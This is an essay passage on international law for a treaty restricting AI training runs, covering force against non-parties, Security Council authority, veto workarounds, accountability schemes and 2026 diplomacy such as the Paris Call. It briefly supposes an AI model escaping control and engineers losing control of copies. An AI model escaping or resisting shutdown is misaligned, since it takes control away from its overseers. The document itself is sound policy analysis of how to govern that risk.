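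The draft targets non-parties on the view that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. A limit that bound only the countries that joined might also move dangerous training runs to those that refused. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments that understood the danger would want to join, and that even a leader who disagreed would hesitate to defy an alliance of great powers that saw superintelligence as a threat to their lives. If a country went ahead anyway, it says, the alliance might have to use military force.

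This may well be how such a coalition would deter State B, but governments do not gain a right of self-defense because many of them share State A's fear. Nor could they lawfully get State B to sign by threatening to bomb it, because the Vienna Convention voids any treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force. The governments that negotiated the Convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. The coalition could therefore offer State B access to AI chips in return for joining, and could probably also threaten it with sanctions.

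The UN Charter limits what the coalition's members can promise even to one another. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other agreement. If State A bombed State B under Article XII and the Security Council ordered sanctions against State A, the other parties would have to impose them despite having promised not to.

The peremptory ban on aggression would have more drastic consequences, because it covers bombing a state that has neither attacked anyone nor consented. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is entirely void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. A clause authorizing the bombing of non-parties could therefore also void the treaty's limits on training and its inspection provisions.

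A judge would probably try to save the treaty by reading Article XII narrowly, so that it permitted force against a non-party only where Article 51 already did. The treaty would survive, but it would add nothing to State A's right to strike a state that had not joined. Negotiators who wanted the limits to last would do better to leave out the authorization to use force against non-parties.

### The Security Council route

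The Security Council could reach non-parties because its decisions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, bind every UN member. It has made general rules this way before, as in 2004, when it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. In 2014 it also described the Ebola outbreak in Africa as a threat to the peace, even though nobody had intended it.

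The Council could therefore impose a worldwide limit on training runs, send inspectors, and authorize particular states to disable a data center if the inspectors reported a breach. The resolution would have to specify who decides whether a breach has occurred, since the United States and Britain disagreed about that before invading Iraq in 2003.

The Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to the peace, so the Council, unlike judges, could also settle the disagreement about how much risk to tolerate. It could decide that even a 0.1 percent risk was too high. This would be a political decision by 15 governments, several of them with AI projects of their own, and State B might reasonably think it unfair. But because the decision would be joint, the most alarmed state would be less likely to act on a mistake.

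If State B is a permanent member, it can veto all of this. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement.

Governments have found one way to reverse the effect of the veto. When the Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it provided that the old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-performance unless it voted to keep them suspended. A single permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by using its veto in that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, though Russia and China denied that the three were entitled to use it. A similar rule could impose sanctions automatically on a state that exceeded the limit on training.

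It is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to the same rule for military force, since each would give up its power to veto an attack on its own data centers. In practice, the Council would probably authorize force only against countries that had neither a veto nor a powerful ally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, because it allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that have vetoes. But most states accepted that treaty voluntarily, whereas the Council would impose this limit on them.

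### Buchanan and Keohane on accountability

A government can abuse a veto as well as a right to attack. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed to discourage both abuses by making states answer for their decisions. A state that wanted to use preventive force would present its evidence to the Security Council beforehand and agree to an impartial inquiry afterwards. If the inquiry found the attack unjustified, the attacker would face penalties, such as paying for the damage. If it found the attack justified, the states that had opposed it would have to share the costs. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies and would face the same inquiry afterwards.

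The scheme would give State A a reason not to exaggerate its evidence and give State B's allies a reason not to protect State B automatically. It would need new institutions, because under current law a coalition of democracies has no more power to authorize preventive force than a single state does. It would also look partisan if State B were China, since many of the democracies judging the case would be allies of the United States.

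The inquiry would be harder for AI than for hidden weapons. Investigators can search a country for chemical shells, but after State A destroyed the data center they could not find out whether the model would have escaped. They could check whether State A had concealed contrary evidence and whether State B had refused inspections. If the two governments had agreed on a numerical limit, investigators could also use the surviving chips and records to work out whether State B had exceeded it. Such a limit would make Buchanan and Keohane's scheme more practical for AI, though investigators would be judging whether State B had broken a rule, not how dangerous its model was.

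Penalties after an attack also do little about the worst outcomes. State A could deposit the price of the data center before attacking and forfeit the money if the inquiry ruled against it, but no deposit could make up for a nuclear war.

### How far governments have come

Lawyers and AI executives are asking for international rules. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the executives' warnings about AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. Harold Koh, a law professor, opposed letting states use preventive force on their own judgment, so one would expect him to prefer regulation.

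A week later, on 23 September 2026, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for common standards for measuring AI capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also wanted ways for states to assess and verify what advanced systems can do.

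The permanent members were far from agreeing on a limit. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, France wanted common rules and stronger safeguards within the UN, but the American representative said rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause it. Russia's representative said each state should decide on its own controls. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared global governance. A resolution limiting training runs could pass only if the United States and Russia both changed their positions or at least abstained.

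The United States and China have made some progress between themselves. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes talks in September about notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, despite American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the subsequent summit between Presidents Trump and Xi produced no formal AI agreement. But the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

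Even the U.S. and Chinese announcements used different terms. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House statement refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement refers to AI. The difference is harmless in a press release, but a treaty banning superintelligence would need a definition that both governments interpret the same way.

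A channel for incidents could be very useful on day 100 if State B's engineers lost control of the system and needed help abroad to shut down its copies. It would also let State A ask about the training run before day 30. But State B would not have to answer, and the channel would not limit what State B may train. The paper proposing the draft agreement sketches six stages toward its goal, with secure communication between the two governments in the second stage and negotiations on a ban on large training runs in the third.

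Nine governments, including those of France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models for loss of control and other risks, and to publish findings that are not sensitive. The companies also promised mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. The common framework and published findings could narrow the gap between two governments' estimates of the danger by giving their scientists comparable test results.

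However, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. It is a political declaration, not a treaty, and it leaves safety standards to national authorities. If State B had signed, it would have promised to work toward common tests and share warnings of serious incidents, but it could still start its training run on day 30 without breaking any agreed limit.
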